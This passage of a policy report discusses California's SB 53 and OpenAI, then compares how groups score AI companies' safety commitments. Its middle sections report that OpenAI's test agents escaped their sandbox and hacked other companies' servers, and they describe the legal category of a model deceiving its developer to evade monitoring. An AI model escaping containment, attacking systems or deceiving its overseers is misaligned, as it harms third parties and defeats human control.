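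OpenAI could argue that it promised only to assign the tiers, which it might have done privately. Assigning them privately would probably not be enough, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducts under its framework, with the results. The complaint looks well founded on the public evidence, but no court has ruled on it.

The maximum fine depends on what counts as a violation. It is $3 million if each release is one violation, and $12 million if each missing tier is, since three releases with four categories each make twelve. Neither sum would matter much to OpenAI. The effect on the next framework may be more important, because a company accused of omitting its tiers can comply by publishing them or by no longer promising them. A saved copy of the May version would let a tracer check whether the tiers remain in its successor.

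Only the attorney general can bring a case for these penalties. In February, the office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). By early December, there was no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

### The hack outside the reporting rule

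California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet its reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack seemed like the kind of event for which the state had created incident reports. But in most cases, SB 53 requires a report only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, so breaking into another company's servers is not enough.

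A fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is slightly narrower than that, because it applies to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The article may well be right that the incident fell outside the law, since the state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the danger rose materially.

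The answer might have been different under the EU code, because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents and requires a first report on them within five days. When KQED wrote about the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. If the other developers had no duty to report such failures, their silence is weak evidence that they had none.

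OpenAI then asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Enforcement through older laws

Officials who wanted to act on the attack used other laws. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Tests like these are part of how OpenAI assesses its models for severe risks, as it promised to do in Seoul. The officials had good reason to object to how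 OpenAI ran the tests, but a long halt would have left the company knowing less about its own models.

Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California issued one at the end of September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

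California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta accused the company of stonewalling the state's investigations and endangering public and private computer systems, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because California can treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. OpenAI will have a chance to answer these allegations in court.

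A central allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while its staff ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Bonta is therefore using ordinary consumer law to challenge a safety claim, which he could have done even if California had never passed SB 53.

Companies therefore had a legal reason to avoid precise claims that might prove false even before the frontier AI laws, and it applied to blog posts and interviews as much as to frameworks. If California wins, OpenAI and its competitors may take more care to make their safety claims true, but they may also make fewer claims that anyone can check.

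## Scoring how much of a commitment was carried out

Someone who has traced a promise through a company's policy, staff, tests and decisions still has to judge how much of it the company carried out. Several groups publish scores for AI companies, and the same company can score well with one group and badly with another, in large part because the groups measure different things.

A score can measure whether a text exists, whether the text is good, or whether the company's conduct followed it. METR's comparison of frameworks measures the first. It lists capability thresholds as present in nine of the twelve published policies, whether or not the thresholds are sensible. To judge whether a text is good, a scorer needs a standard to compare it with. Judging conduct requires evidence about real models, and companies often keep that evidence private.

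### Sixteen companies and the White House pledges

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the 2023 White House pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025. They covered the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to wording in the pledges. For example, they split the commitment on protecting model weights into three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

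A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's average for this commitment is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks by default in the results because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average falls to 17 per cent.

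This study mostly measures companies' conduct as they describe it themselves. Some points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies got one for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat every company alike, the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it.

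Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76 per cent), which they call substantial agreement. But two people who each guessed "yes" 53 per cent of the time would agree on about half the answers by chance, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 answers, about seven per company, by discussion. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, the same as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, so the study separates strong companies from weak ones much more reliably than it ranks the leaders.

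### Twelve frameworks and the standards of older industries

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the text of the twelve published frameworks in a December 2025 study. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, with a firm "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". The median framework scored 18 per cent.

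The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, and risk analysis covers how much risk it accepts and where it sets thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Cohere | Median of twelve | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
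| Risk analysis | 21% | 28% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 16% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 16% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic and Cohere are at opposite ends of the range of scores. Risk identification has the lowest median, mainly because hardly any company describes how it looks for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. But SaferAI considers risk analysis the weakest area, since even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39 per cent on it. For example, none of the twelve sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

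The last column shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. The overall score of 54 per cent is three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. That score is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also selects the scorers' most generous judgements.

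SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, so a high score would not prove that the framework works. A company could earn marks for a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

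### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute combines all three measures in its AI Safety Index. The fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged them. The table includes the two domains most relevant to the Seoul promises.

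| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral AI | F | 0.33 | F | F |

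The frameworks grade is mainly about each framework's text. It uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, so a similar result does not independently confirm SaferAI's findings. Companies without a framework could still gain some marks for signing relevant commitments. Zhipu therefore seems to have gained marks for promising in Seoul to publish a framework, which it hasn't done.

The risk assessment grade comes closer to measuring what companies do, because it covers tests they have run on their current flagship models. The experts considered OpenAI's testing the broadest. They also noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which a score for the framework alone would not reflect. But the institute relies mostly on what companies publish and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

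The letter grades can exaggerate small differences, so it is safer to cite the numerical scores. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the full report gives it a C in the table but a C+ in one passage. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points.

Grades are also hard to compare between editions. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, but the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition, so its grade may have fallen partly because it disclosed less. The institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause pledges is firmer, because anyone can check it against the old policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had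 a lasting replacement.

### One clause scored three ways

In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and check their models against them. xAI is useful to score on this clause because its policy contains unusually precise numbers and there is some evidence of how it treated a real model.

xAI passes on whether a text exists. METR includes it among the nine companies with capability thresholds. Even this is debatable, because SaferAI reports that the specific capability thresholds in xAI's February 2025 draft were missing from the final version that August. The remaining limits, such as the one on restricted biology and chemistry questions, measure what a model will answer more than what it can do. But the Seoul text allows several kinds of threshold, so a pass seems fair.

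The closest measure of the text's quality is the 21 per cent that SaferAI gave xAI for risk analysis. xAI gets some credit for stating how much harm it wants to prevent: more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It states no such figure for losing control of a model, and it hedges its promise to shut a system down. Its score is still above the median and the same as Anthropic's.

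Judging conduct requires looking at a real model, such as Grok 4. xAI released it in July 2025 without a model card, although the company had promised in its policy to share evaluation results. According to SaferAI, Grok 4 scored above the draft policy's thresholds on cyber tests, and a month later xAI published the final policy without those thresholds. This looks bad, but xAI could reply that the draft covered only future models, which may have excluded Grok 4.

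A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" and gave the company a D- for risk assessment.

| Measure | Scorer | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text exists | METR | yes | yes |
| The text is good | SaferAI, risk analysis | 21% | 21% |
| Conduct followed it | Safety Index, risk assessment | D- | C+ |

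The first two measures don't distinguish xAI from Anthropic, but the third gives them very different scores. A writer could therefore report that xAI kept its promise, kept about a fifth of it, or barely kept it, and cite a published score for each claim.

The comparison is rough, because the second and third scores cover more than this clause and the Index uses later evidence. A fair entry would say that xAI set thresholds of about average quality for the industry, and that there is little sign it used them to decide on a release. The Grok 4 release may have been a breach, but the evidence does not prove it.

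### Silence and redactions

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator when they found no public evidence for it. Only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have protected its model weights very well, had good reasons not to publicize it, and still scored zero.

The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that because companies made these pledges in public, it is fair to judge them on public evidence. Each company also has control over its own score, because it decides what to publish. For every indicator on protecting model weights, at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

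This defence is decent, because counting silence as "unknown" has problems too. Meta's score for protecting model weights could then be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and companies would learn that they can avoid a bad grade by saying nothing.

The Seoul text allows a better solution, because paragraph VII is a promise to publish. Unless one of that paragraph's exceptions applies, a scorer can mark unexplained silence as a failure under paragraph VII and as "unknown" under the paragraph on safeguards. The company then loses marks for not publishing, and the scorer doesn't have to guess whether it kept its promise on safeguards.

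Redacted text needs to be treated differently from text that was never written. In its first risk report under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix from the contents list. A scorer can't know whether the appendix would raise or lower the score. Giving it zero would treat Anthropic like a company that wrote nothing, even though Anthropic disclosed that it had withheld something. It is better to record whether an independent outsider has read the full text and what that person was free to report.

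SaferAI faces a similar problem when companies leave practices out of their frameworks. It concedes that it may underrate a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework, or overrate one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. It argues that frameworks exist to make companies accountable, so companies should publish the practices it scores. It adds that outsiders can't tell these two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

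### Duties that do not fit

Some commitments don't apply to every company that signed them. The White House pledges include marking AI-generated images and audio, but several signatories don't make models that generate either. Wang and colleagues gave those companies full marks, which helped raise the average for this commitment to 92 per cent. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 84 per cent.

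These default points can make up much of a company's total. Anthropic received 4 of its 24 points this way, and Palantir received 7 of its 14 in the detailed results. Leaving out the duties that the researchers thought did not apply to each company lowers Anthropic's score from 80 to 77 per cent and Palantir's from 47 to 30.

The researchers explain each default and blame the uniform wording of the pledges. They recommend that governments write separate commitments for different kinds of company. Until then, "not applicable" is a clearer entry than a point for something the company doesn't do.

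### Weights that the scorer chooses

How companies rank can depend on how a scorer combines the parts. In the White House study, Google scores 77 per cent and Microsoft 73 if all 30 indicators count equally. If the eight commitments count equally, Microsoft leads by 74 to 72. Microsoft did better on third-party reporting, which has only two indicators, while Google did better on public reporting, which has seven. The second method gives these two commitments the same weight.

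SaferAI takes the simple approach of giving its four groups equal weight, but other weights would change the results. If only risk identification and risk analysis counted, OpenAI would lead with 30 per cent, and xAI's 21.5 would be close to Anthropic's 23.5. If only the other two groups counted, Anthropic would score 45 per cent and xAI 10.5. SaferAI publishes its weights, along with more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so readers who disagree can redo the calculation.

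The Future of Life Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so that its experts can emphasise what they consider most important. It admits that this makes the grades less consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out how much any one indicator mattered. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey and on another for endorsing the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, but neither indicator measures whether a company has kept its promises on testing or thresholds.

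### Standards from nuclear power and aviation

None of the twelve frameworks expresses acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, perhaps partly because nobody knows how to do it well. Operators of nuclear plants can estimate the probability of an accident because they have decades of records on how parts fail. AI developers have few comparable records, and they replace their models every few months. If a company tried to state the yearly chance of a catastrophe, it might produce a precise number with little evidence to support it.

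SaferAI replies that it deliberately chose a demanding standard to show regulators and investors how far AI companies are behind industries with mature risk management. It accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Its stronger reply is that a company could score 54 per cent just by copying practices its competitors have already written down.

The objection is fair for probabilities but much weaker for governance. A company doesn't need accident statistics to name the person who can stop a release, or to promise not to interfere with an outside evaluator's findings. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere. The best existing practices would score 75 per cent on governance, their highest score in any area, while the median company scores only 20 per cent.

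### A protocol for scoring one commitment

The following steps work for a single clause or a whole declaration:

1. Write down the clause, the company, the version of its policy and the last date for evidence. Decide what would count as a pass before looking at the evidence.
2. Check that the clause applies to the company. If it doesn't, enter "not applicable" and leave it out of any total.
3. Give separate answers on whether a text exists, whether it is good and whether conduct followed it. For each, choose "yes", "partly", "no" or "unknown", and don't average the three.
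4. For silence, enter "no" only if the company promised to disclose the information and no exception applies. Otherwise enter "unknown".
5. Note where each piece of evidence came from. A company's own statement is weaker than a report from an outsider who saw the records and could publish freely.
6. Ask a second person to score the same evidence without seeing the first answers. Publish how often the two agreed and which answers they disputed.
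7. If readers need a total, publish the weights and calculate it again with different ones. If two companies change places, report a tie.
8. Send the draft to the company with a deadline, and publish any reply next to the score.
9. Score the clause again when the company changes its policy or releases a major model, and keep the old entry so that readers can see what changed.
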